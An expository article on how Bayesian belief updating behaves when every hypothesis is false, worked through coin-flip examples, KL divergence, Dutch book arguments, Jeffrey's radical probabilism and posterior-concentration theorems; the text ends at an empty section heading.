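# Belief updating when every hypothesis is wrong

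## Bayes' rule and the assumption that one hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. An agent, such as a person or a program, starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. When data arrive, the agent raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the data were likely and lowers the rest. Much of modern statistics is based on the rule, economists use it to describe how rational people learn, and many philosophers of science treat it as the logic of evidence.

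The best-known guarantee of Bayes' rule is that an agent's beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 if one of the hypotheses is true and there are at most countably many of them. If none is true, the beliefs may stay wrong forever. De Heide (2021) describes both cases in *Bayesian learning* and adds that starting with more hypotheses doesn't remove the condition, because no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. This raises the question of what the rule still guarantees when every hypothesis is false, and what could repair or replace it.

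### The rule for a finite set of hypotheses

Take hypotheses H₁, H₂, …, H_N. Each one is a probability distribution over data, so it fixes a probability for every sequence of observations that might occur. The whole set is the agent's hypothesis class, which statisticians also call the model. Before seeing any data the agent gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability P(Hᵢ), and these numbers sum to 1. The probability of the observed data E under a hypothesis, P(E | Hᵢ), is the *likelihood* of that hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior* probability:

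P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

The denominator P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1. With only two hypotheses, odds are easier to work with because the denominator cancels, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

To forecast the next observation, the agent averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses in its class, weighting each by its posterior probability. The resulting *predictive distribution* need not match any single hypothesis in the class. But a hypothesis outside the class has prior probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

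### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent is certain that it lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, independently on each flip. The agent finds the two equally plausible, so the prior odds are 1:1.

A head has probability 2/3 under one hypothesis and 1/3 under the other, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds, one head makes the odds 2:1. The 2/3 hypothesis then has posterior probability 2/3, and the forecast probability of a head on the next flip is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

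| Flips so far | Odds for the 2/3 hypothesis | Its posterior probability | Forecast of heads on the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1:1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heads | 2:1 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| heads, heads | 4:1 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| heads, tails | 1:1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both hypotheses are false, but the agent's first forecast is exactly right because the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2. Updating on the first flip makes the forecast wrong whichever way the coin lands, so an agent that never updated would have predicted this coin better.

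An agent with even odds on the two hypotheses makes the same prediction about the next flip as an agent who thinks the coin is fair, but a different one about the next two flips. The agent who thinks the coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4. The undecided agent puts the probability at 5/18, the average of 4/9 and 1/9, because it thinks a first head makes a second more likely. Over a long series of flips, the undecided agent's odds keep wandering, sometimes very far from even.

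### Log loss and KL divergence

Comparing wrong hypotheses requires a measure of how wrong they are. The usual measure is *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A lower loss is better. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster who gave heads a probability of 1/2 has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A probability of 2/3 gives a loss of 0.405, and 1/3 gives 1.099. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and infinite if the forecaster gave the event probability zero.

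*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, gives the usual argument for log loss. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating their real probabilities, and it is the only such rule that depends solely on the probability given to what was observed. Log loss is also already part of Bayes' rule. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the likelihood of a hypothesis is e raised to the power of minus its total log loss on the data, so apart from the prior, Bayes' rule ranks hypotheses only by log loss.

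The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when the data come from another. For the fair coin and the 2/3 hypothesis the calculation takes one line:

½ ln(½ ÷ ⅔) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ⅓) = ½ ln(9/8) ≈ 0.059

The 1/3 hypothesis has the same divergence by symmetry, so the agent's two hypotheses are equally bad. If the coin had landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the divergence would be about 0.010 for the 2/3 hypothesis and 0.148 for the 1/3 hypothesis. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. With data from the 2/3 coin and a forecast of 1/2, the divergence is 0.057 rather than 0.059.

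An analyst can estimate which of two hypotheses is closer in KL divergence to an unknown process by comparing their average log losses on data. This works, even though the divergences themselves can't be computed directly, because the difference between them equals the difference between the hypotheses' expected log losses, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) note in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The hypothesis in the class with the smallest divergence is called the *best hypothesis*, or the "pseudo-truth" in much of the literature. It is best only by this measure, so it may still be a poor hypothesis, or not the best one for some other purpose.

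### Misspecified, realizable, M-open

A hypothesis class is *well-specified* if it contains the distribution that generates the data, and *misspecified* otherwise. The coin agent's class is misspecified because 1/2 is not in it.

*Realizability* requires that the true process be in the class and also have positive prior probability. This condition is simple to apply to a finite class. In a continuous class, such as every coin bias between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact value probability zero, but an agent with that prior will still learn the bias of any coin. The useful condition for a continuous class is that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

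Game theorists call the same assumption a *grain of truth*. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1990) considered two players who play the same game repeatedly, each choosing a best response to private beliefs about the other's strategy. If each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, both will eventually predict the play accurately and reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

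In games, it is hard to ensure that each player considers the other's actual strategy possible, because what a player does depends on that player's own beliefs. A forecaster's hypotheses about the weather, by contrast, do not change the weather. If the players consider a richer set of strategies, the best responses to beliefs about that set become more complicated and may again fall outside it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had produced only small classes that contain a grain of truth, along with several impossibility results. The paper presents a large class that contains every computable strategy, together with best responses to reasonable beliefs over the class.

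The construction relies on a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. A program can approximate the resulting strategies to any precision, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. The construction therefore shows that such a class can exist, but does not yet give players a usable prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a study of learning among several agents, still describes the assumption as "notoriously hard to satisfy" for large hypothesis classes.

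Statisticians also use three terms from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook, in which M stands for the list of candidate models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) summarises them. A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which it is. It is M-complete if the truth is not on the list and the analyst has a fuller account of it than the listed models give, but uses them because they are easier to compute with or explain. It is M-open if the analyst knows that the truth is not on the list and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

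Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prefer a stronger reading, on which a problem is M-open only if nobody can conceive of a true model. The choice of reading matters because KL divergence from the truth is undefined without a true distribution, although one can still add up log losses on the observed data.

A class of hypotheses is misspecified if it leaves out the process that generates the data, whether or not anyone knows this. Whether a problem is M-open, however, depends on what the analyst knows. The coin agent is sure that one of its two hypotheses is true, so from its point of view the problem is M-closed. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes the same gap in everyday research, where the idealised Bayesian agent is certain that some hypothesis in the class is exactly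 and completely true, but the scientist who uses the method is not.

### Why real models are almost always wrong

Outside games of chance and textbook exercises, models are usually misspecified. According to Jewson's review, the assumptions behind Bayes' rule are almost never satisfied. A full prior over a continuous parameter requires infinitely many probability statements, more than anyone could elicit from an expert. The likelihood must also match how the data were generated, which is difficult to achieve for large observational data sets. The influence of a poor prior fades in ordinary parametric models as data accumulate, but collecting more data generally does not correct a wrong likelihood.

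Much of the error is deliberate, since a model that left nothing out would be useless. Gelman and Shalizi describe modelling as a balance between accuracy and tractability. In their example, a first model of how income affects voting in the United States let states differ in their overall leaning but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was actually much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The revised model then failed on data from the 2008 election. Gelman and Shalizi argue that every model used in social science is false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them.

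The statistician George Box argued in 1976 that since all models are wrong, adding detail will not produce a correct one, and the scientist should instead "seek an economical description of natural phenomena" (quoted in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*, 2025). *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) likewise describes the *M*-open setting as more realistic for economists' work, although most theoretical results assume the *M*-closed one.

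A reasoner also cannot hold a complete model of a world that it is part of, no matter how much effort it makes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that such a model would have to include a complete model of the reasoner, which would be as big as the reasoner itself and leave no room for anything else. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by treating the agent as a program that runs inside a larger computation. The agent occupies a finite part of an unbounded world, so the world has the greater capacity however large the agent grows. The argument applies to an agent that tries to include a complete model of the world among its hypotheses. It does not prove that every small model is wrong, since even a modest agent could have an exactly correct model of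 one coin.

### Predicting well and acting well

Whether Bayes' rule still works with a misspecified class depends partly on what the agent uses it for. Probabilities that give good forecasts can still lead to bad decisions.

The coin example shows that a forecast can do fairly well on log loss and still lead to a bad bet. After two heads, the agent's forecast is 3/5, and its expected extra log loss on the next flip is only about 0.020, a third of what it would be under either hypothesis alone. Suppose the agent is offered a ticket for 55 cents that pays one dollar if the next flip is heads. It expects to gain 5 cents, so it buys the ticket, but because the coin is fair, it loses 5 cents on average. If the ticket had cost 45 or 65 cents, the same faulty forecast would have led to the right choice. Whether the error matters depends on the ticket's price, which log loss doesn't take into account.

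In a regression problem studied by Grünwald and van Ommen, the Bayesian predictive distribution had lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the class but did badly when judged by squared error. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a Bayesian forecaster's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior probability, whether or not the class contains the truth. They found no comparable result for actions. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans optimally given its beliefs. The existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well all assumed that the true environment was among the hypotheses.

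## What the probability of a false hypothesis means, and why update by Bayes' rule

Bayesians usually read the prior probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true. This reading fails for an analyst who knows that every hypothesis under consideration is false. If a hypothesis h is certainly false, then "not h" has probability 1, so by the axioms of probability h has probability 0. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the analyst would have to discard every hypothesis before seeing any data. The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018).

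Vassend's main example is a model of how a tropical storm's maximum windspeed Y depends on its minimum pressure X:

Y = α(1010 − X)ⁿ + ε

Each choice of α, n and the error term ε is one hypothesis. The formula relies on physically impossible idealisations, so the analyst knows in advance that no choice is true. Linguists face the same problem with family trees of languages, which assume that a language splits instantly and that its branches stay separate forever.

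We could instead give the probability to the statement "h is the best hypothesis in the class", which may well be true, but Vassend points out that this statement lacks the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs. In the coin example, unlike the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 2/3, the statement "2/3 is closer to the truth than 1/3" doesn't determine a probability of heads, because it holds both for a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time and for one that always lands heads. Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder suggested in 2013 that analysts give models odds instead of probabilities. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two false models are just as hard to interpret.

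### Closest to the truth, or true by supposition

Vassend's own solution keeps the hypotheses and their likelihoods but changes what the probability means. On the *verisimilitude* reading, P(h) is the probability that h is the hypothesis in the class that is closest to the truth. This requires a measure of closeness, and the right measure depends on the analyst's goal. Suppose an analyst fits straight lines to the storm data, knowing that the true curve is fairly flat but not straight. An engineer who wants a building to survive strong winds cares about the largest error. Certain steep lines cannot be the closest by that measure, so they get a prior of zero. If only the smallest error mattered, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect. Steep lines would then deserve more prior probability, because they are more likely to cross it.

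Jan Sprenger proposed the *counterfactual* reading, on which P(h) is the probability of h on the supposition that some member of the class is true. Vassend makes this supposition precise using David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. The analyst considers the possible world most similar to ours in which some member is true, and judges how likely h is to be the true member there. Any ranking of worlds by similarity yields a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so Vassend concludes that the two readings are equivalent. Ilkka Niiniluoto, in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), agrees with the basic idea but thinks the technical details need correction.

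Both readings make sense of an agent's beliefs even when its best hypothesis is bad. Suppose the agent that considers only biases of 1/3 and 2/3 meets a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time. After 19 heads and one tail, its odds for the 2/3 hypothesis are more than 260,000 to 1. That confidence is justified on either reading, since 2/3 is the closer value, and if one of the two had to be true it would surely be 2/3. But the agent will now sell for 70 cents a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. It expects to gain about 3 cents per ticket but loses 25 cents on average.

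This is a serious objection to using either reading for decisions. An agent finds the expected value of an act by averaging its payoffs under the different hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. On the ordinary reading, each weight is the probability of facing that payoff. On the other two, the agent knows that none of the hypotheses describes its situation, and neither reading explains why it should average the payoffs with these weights. The probability of being closest also doesn't measure how bad the closest hypothesis is, or how much worse the runner-up is. If the analyst defined closeness as the money earned by following a hypothesis, a high probability would be a reason to follow that hypothesis, but still not a reason to average it with the others.

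### A sure loss for an agent that does not condition

Bets on observable events avoid this puzzle, because a coin flip settles a bet on heads whether or not any hypothesis is true. The best-known argument for updating by Bayes' rule, or *conditioning*, uses such bets. An agent conditions on evidence E when it sets its new probability for any event A to its old conditional probability P(A | E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts that Lewis proved that an agent with any updating rule other than conditioning is vulnerable to a Dutch book, and that Paul Teller published the proof in 1973.

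The proof needs bets at two different times. An older Dutch book argument shows that an agent's prices at a single moment should obey the probability axioms. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) points out that this argument does not imply that tomorrow's price for A should equal today's conditional price.

Take the coin agent with even odds on 1/3 and 2/3, whose forecast of heads rises from 1/2 to 5/9 after a first head. Suppose it plans to ignore the first flip and keep forecasting 1/2. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer it three bets:

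1. Before the first flip, the agent pays $20 for a ticket worth $36 if both flips land heads. The bookmaker refunds the $20 if the first flip lands tails. The price looks fair, because 5/9 of $36 is $20.
2. At the same time, the agent pays $1 for a ticket worth $2 if the first flip lands heads.
3. If the first flip does land heads, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket worth $36 if the second flip also lands heads. The agent's forecast is still 1/2, so it accepts $18.

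| Agent's gain or loss | Tails first | Heads, heads | Heads, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable ticket on two heads | 0 | +$16 | −$20 |
| Ticket on a first head | −$1 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Ticket sold after a first head | no bet | −$18 | +$18 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Susan Vineberg gives the general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. For each dollar staked on A, the agent loses P(E) times the gap between P(A | E) and its planned new probability. If the agent plans to overreact to the evidence, the bookmaker reverses the bets. In an earlier *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008) in the same encyclopedia, William Talbott gives an example in which an agent who should move to 1/2 plans to move to 6/10 instead and loses two cents in every outcome.

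### The premises of the argument

The argument first assumes that the agent will buy or sell at any price that matches its probabilities. Real agents can refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse all three bets and guarantee the agent a dollar. Vineberg therefore treats the sure loss as a sign of tension in the agent's valuations, not as a practical danger. The coin agent values a second head, given a first, at 5/9 today and plans to value it at 1/2 tomorrow. The loss doesn't show which number is wrong, because the agent could avoid it either by conditioning or by changing today's conditional price to 1/2 and keeping the plan.

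The agent must also learn E with certainty and learn nothing else that bears on A. If it sees the first flip land heads and also notices that the coin is bent, it has good reason to abandon the price it set for the case where it learns only that the flip landed heads.

The third premise is that the agent has fixed its updating rule in advance. Bas van Fraassen observed that if it hasn't, the bookmaker has no strategy that guarantees a profit. An agent with no rule can therefore respond to a head in any way it likes without facing a certain loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* accepts van Fraassen's point but defends the argument for agents who do adopt a rule.

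Finally, the bookmaker must know the agent's update rule, or at least the direction in which it departs from conditioning. Suppose the bookmaker sells the first two tickets above, expecting the agent to stay at 1/2, but the agent moves to 11/18 after a head. The bookmaker then sells the third ticket for $22 instead of $18, and gains $3 if the first flip lands heads but still loses $1 if it lands tails.

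None of these premises requires a true hypothesis, so the argument applies to the coin agent even though both of its hypotheses are false. Brian Skyrms proved that an agent that conditions is safe from a certain loss, but it can still make bad bets, such as the 55-cent ticket on a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the agent that planned to stay at 1/2 had the right forecast for the second flip, even though it was certain to lose money.

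The argument also does not cover the probability that a hypothesis is "best", as Vassend explains in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019). Dutch book arguments, like the standard argument that conditioning maximises expected accuracy, require the prior and the likelihood to form a single joint distribution over hypotheses and evidence. An analyst who scores hypotheses by their largest error has no such distribution. Vassend derives two updating rules for these cases. One multiplies the prior by whatever score suits the goal, and reduces to Bayes' rule when that score is the likelihood.

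The other rule adds the score to the prior, then shifts the results by a constant and sets any negative ones to zero, so that they sum to 1. For example, priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 give new probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Under this rule, unlike under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis whose probability has fallen to zero can regain probability if it scores well later. The ordinary posterior can also be defended without bets, because it solves an optimisation problem that balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior.

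### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the premises that evidence is certain and that the agent knows how it will update. He called his view *radical probabilism* and the orthodox view dogmatic. Abram Demski explains the difference in the essay *Radical Probabilism*. Both sides accept that beliefs change over time and that they obey the probability axioms at each moment. The orthodox Bayesian also assumes that only observations change beliefs, that the agent is certain of what it has observed, and that learning E leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged (*rigidity*).

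*Jeffrey conditioning* is the rule for an agent that is unsure what it saw but keeps its conditional probabilities fixed. If experience moves the probability of A to c, the new probability of any B is

P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A)

Suppose the coin agent sees the first flip in poor light and ends up 80 per cent sure that it landed heads. The table compares the agent's updated beliefs with the result of ordinary conditioning, which treats heads as certain.

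| Outcome of two flips | Before | After the glimpse | After a certain head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Heads, tails | 0.222 | 0.356 | 0.444 |
| Tails, heads | 0.222 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Forecast of a second head | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.556 |

The order of two such updates can matter. If a second glimpse then sets the probability of a second head to 80 per cent, the probability of a first head rises to about 82 per cent, because the agent thinks the flips are related. If the glimpses come in the opposite order, the probability of a first head ends at 80 per cent and that of a second head at about 82. The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to record how strongly each glimpse favours heads, say 4 to 1, and multiply the odds of heads by that ratio, in which case the order makes no difference.

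Any agent that commits in advance to a rule that conflicts with Jeffrey's is vulnerable to a Dutch book, but Vineberg notes that Jeffrey did not consider rigidity a strict requirement. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that Jeffrey conditioning conflicts with the aim of having accurate beliefs unless one assumes rigidity, and they describe the rule that accuracy favours otherwise. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that rigidity is a mistake when someone who learns that E is true also changes their mind about what made it true.

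Jeffrey allowed changes of belief that follow no rule known to the agent. Demski gives the example of someone who sees a convincing proof that P = NP, an open conjecture in computer science that most experts think is false. This person may have no idea beforehand what they would conclude from such a proof. Demski's main reason for allowing such changes is that people and programs can improve their beliefs just by thinking for longer, and cannot predict the result of a calculation before they finish it.

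### What still binds the agent

A radical probabilist's current belief must still equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have later. Suppose an agent gives a candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, but expects to give 50 per cent, on average, tomorrow. A bookmaker sells the agent a one-dollar ticket on the candidate for 60 cents. The bookmaker also pays the agent 50 cents for a promise to hand over tomorrow whatever sum the agent then considers a fair price for the ticket. The next day the agent hands over that sum, and the bookmaker uses it to buy the ticket back. The agent has lost 10 cents whatever its new belief is, and the bookmaker didn't need to know how the agent would update.

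By the same reasoning, some sensible people would count as irrational. Talbott imagined a woman who is 99 per cent sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten, and will put the probability at 10 per cent because she eats spaghetti about one day in ten. David Christensen imagined someone who has just taken a drug that will make him believe he can fly. Neither should adjust today's belief to match the later one, though both are open to a sure loss. These cases count against treating every Dutch book as proof of irrationality, including the Dutch book for conditioning.

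Demski answers that an agent only needs to trust future beliefs that come from reasoning it considers sound, which excludes beliefs caused by the drug. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it didn't and called it a sensible interpretation of them.

Demski also holds that an agent shouldn't expect its belief after learning E to differ, on average, from P(A | E). The coin agent therefore still can't plan to ignore a head, although it may end up ignoring one. These requirements do little to make the agent accurate, because an agent that conditions already meets them. Its forecast after one flip will be 5/9 or 4/9 with equal probability. These average to its current forecast of 1/2, but both are wrong for a fair coin. Demski would also require beliefs to settle down and to match observed frequencies, which the theory of logical induction enforces through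 traders.

### The orthodox Bayesian's replies

In a dialogue in Demski's essay, a "dogmatic probabilist" argues to Jeffrey that an uncertain belief must rest on something certain. On this view, someone who looks at a cloth in dim light and becomes 80 per cent sure that it is red is at least certain of having had the experience. Jeffrey asks which certain proposition accounts for the 80 per cent. Merely having had some experience is too little to support it, and the viewer doesn't know in detail what light reached the eye or what signals passed through the optic nerve.

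A commenter suggested a better answer for the dogmatist, which is to condition on the report instead of the event. If a neighbour calls to say that a burglar alarm went off, the owner can be certain of the call and allow for the chance that the neighbour is mistaken. This gives the same result as Pearl's method. Demski replied that the agent would then need a model of everything that could corrupt the report, which makes it even harder to include the truth in the hypothesis class. The commenter thought this was only a difference of degree, but gave a harder case in which a wartime enemy deliberately sends true information about its forces, and the recipient has no idea how likely the enemy was to do this under each hypothesis.

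The dogmatist also objects that something must produce the updates. If a formula does, the updates are predictable, and a predictable agent must be rigid to avoid a sure loss. Jeffrey replies that what matters is whether the agent itself can predict the update. One can still describe almost any change of belief as conditioning on some evidence, if one chooses the likelihoods afterwards to fit. But then Bayes' rule only describes the change and doesn't help the agent make it.

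The dogmatist's last defence is that an agent that gives the fair coin a probability of zero doesn't mind performing badly in a world it is certain it does not inhabit. Jeffrey replies that the real world is too big to be among any agent's hypotheses, so every agent is in the position of the one with the two wrong coins. An agent that accepts this can't dismiss its poor performance as the dogmatist does. On Jeffrey's view, it could stop reacting to each flip and settle on 1/2, but the view doesn't include a procedure for finding that answer.

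## What ordinary updating still guarantees, and what it does not

A Bayesian forecaster's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most a fixed amount, for every possible sequence of data.

### A bound on total log loss

Write π(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, x for the whole sequence of observations, and M(x) for the probability that the agent gave to x before seeing any of it. The proof takes three lines:

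1. M(x) is the sum of π(g) × P(x | g) over all the hypotheses g in the class.
2. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) ≥ π(h) × P(x | h).
3. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives −ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x | h) − ln π(h).

The left side of the last line is the agent's total log loss, because M(x) is the product of the forecasts the agent makes as it updates on each observation. The agent's total therefore exceeds that of h by at most −ln π(h). The agent's *regret* is the gap between its total and that of the best hypothesis. The coin agent, with a prior of 1/2 on each hypothesis, has a regret of at most ln 2, or 0.693. If the best hypothesis had a prior of one in a million, the limit would be 13.8. The limit doesn't grow with the number of observations, so the regret per observation shrinks towards zero.

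In a continuous class, each hypothesis has prior probability zero, so a slightly different bound applies. An agent with a uniform prior over all coin biases has a regret of at most ln(n + 1) after n flips, or 6.9 after 1,000. For larger models, Grünwald and van Ommen give an expected regret of about (k/2) ln n, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest submodel that contains the best hypothesis. They credit the underlying result to Andrew Barron and note that it holds even if the model is "completely wrong".

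The bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, so if they all forecast badly, the agent may too. It also applies only to losses added up from the first observation. Once the posterior probability of h has fallen to one in a billion, the agent can lose up to 20.7 more than h from then on, since the same proof applies with the posterior in place of the prior.

### A thousand flips of a fair coin

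The coin agent's odds for the 2/3 hypothesis are 2 to the power of D, where D is the number of heads minus the number of tails. If the coin is fair, D is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. After 1,000 flips, there is a 55 per cent chance that D is at least 20 or at most −20, which puts the odds above a million to one in favour of one hypothesis or the other. About a third of the time, they are above four billion to one.

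Suppose the coin lands heads 510 times and tails 490 times.

| Forecaster | Total log loss after 1,000 flips |
|---|---|
| Always forecasts 1/2 | 693.1 |
| The 2/3 hypothesis | 745.1 |
| The Bayesian agent | 745.8 |
| The 1/3 hypothesis | 759.0 |

The agent's regret is 0.7, which the bound allows, but its loss is 53 higher than that of someone who stayed at 1/2. Either hypothesis alone has an expected extra loss of 0.059 per flip, or 59 over 1,000 flips. The agent incurs most of this extra loss because it spends most of its time nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other.

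The favourite keeps changing however many flips there are, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that the swings also grow without limit in both directions. The posterior probability of each hypothesis therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. But if the agent's class contains the truth, the same paper shows that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis has at least a 99 per cent chance of never falling below a hundredth of its prior.

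In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski describes how a bookmaker could exploit such swings. When the odds for the 2/3 hypothesis are 1:2, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 33 cents that pays a dollar if that hypothesis is true. When the odds reach 2:1, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 67 cents, then waits for the odds to fall again. The agent accepts every trade because it is certain that its odds will eventually settle, perhaps while the bookmaker is holding a worthless ticket. With a fair coin, the agent keeps losing money. This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because the bookmaker would not be sure to profit if one of the hypotheses were true.

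### Berk's theorem

The fair coin is a special case because the two hypotheses are equally good. If the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the log odds of the 2/3 hypothesis would rise by about 0.14 per flip on average, which is the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences. Random swings grow only with the square root of the number of flips, so the upward trend eventually outweighs them, and the agent becomes certain of the better hypothesis.

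The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, the posterior probability of any small neighbourhood around a particular set of hypotheses tends to 1. For independent observations from a fixed process, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that process. Berk also gave an example in which the set contains several hypotheses and the posterior never settles down among them, as happens with the fair coin.

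Learning can be slower than with a true hypothesis. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, there is a 5.7 per cent chance that tails are ahead after 50 flips and the agent therefore favours the worse hypothesis. If the 2/3 hypothesis were true, the chance would be 0.5 per cent.

Later work made the conclusion more precise and extended it to larger classes. *Asymptotic behavior of Bayes estimates under possibly incorrect models* (Bunke and Milhaud, 1998) proved that the posterior mean is approximately normally distributed across samples. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) covered classes that finitely many parameters cannot describe, and showed that the speed of concentration depends on the size of the class and on how much prior probability lies near the best hypothesis. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*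 (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that putting enough prior probability near the best hypothesis does not always make the posterior concentrate there. In some large classes, the posterior stays on worse hypotheses.

Ties are only partly understood. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, studies the case where many parameter values imply the same distribution, so no data can separate them. In Jin's main example, a worker explains a disappointing career by her ability q and her circumstances c. The model fits perfectly if q is zero, whatever c is, or if q and c both equal a certain positive number, so that bad circumstances exactly cancel her ability.

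The worker comes to blame her ability alone. That explanation requires one coincidence rather than two, so far more parameter values come close to fitting perfectly under it. The odds in its favour grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations. Some parameter values in this example are true, but Jin's theorem also covers misspecified models. The tie in the fair-coin example is different, because biases of 1/3 and 2/3 make different predictions and the odds between them never settle.

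### A coin that defeats a prior over all biases

An obvious remedy for the coin agent is to consider every bias between 0 and 1, which is enough for any ordinary coin. With a uniform prior, its forecast of heads after n flips is the number of heads plus one, divided by n + 2 (Laplace's rule of succession). When the dogmatist in Demski's dialogue suggests this remedy, Jeffrey replies with the example of a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last.

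| Flips so far | Run just finished | Share of heads so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 tails | 0.17 | 0.19 | 125 heads |
| 155 | 125 heads | 0.84 | 0.83 | 625 tails |
| 780 | 625 tails | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3,125 heads |
| 3,905 | 3,125 heads | 0.83 | 0.83 | 15,625 tails |

The share of heads swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever, and the agent becomes more confident with each swing. After 3,905 flips it gives about 95 per cent probability to a bias within 0.012 of 5/6, just before the coin lands tails 15,625 times in a row.

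The bound on log loss still holds. After 780 flips the agent's total loss is about 355, compared with 351 for the best single bias. But a forecaster who started with a forecast of 1/2 and then always gave a 99 per cent chance to a repeat of the last flip would have a total loss of only 22. The agent does almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class, but every hypothesis in that class treats the flips as independent.

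Berk's theorem doesn't apply to this coin, and neither does a much more general theorem in Mildner's *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026). Mildner's theorem allows observations that depend on one another, and classes that contain ever better hypotheses but no best one. But it still assumes that each hypothesis's expected log loss per observation, measured relative to the true process, approaches a limit, and the coin's growing runs keep that loss oscillating. Mildner also gives a counterexample to an earlier theorem by Shalizi on how fast the posterior concentrates when observations are dependent, and describes ties between several best hypotheses as an open problem for continuous priors.

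The dogmatist could add hypotheses about runs, and Jeffrey could then invent another coin. Demski isn't sure who would win. The essay mentions, with many caveats, a theorem that no computable prior guarantees convergence once the possible observations are rich enough. The theorem might not apply to uncomputable priors.

### When the best hypothesis is the wrong answer

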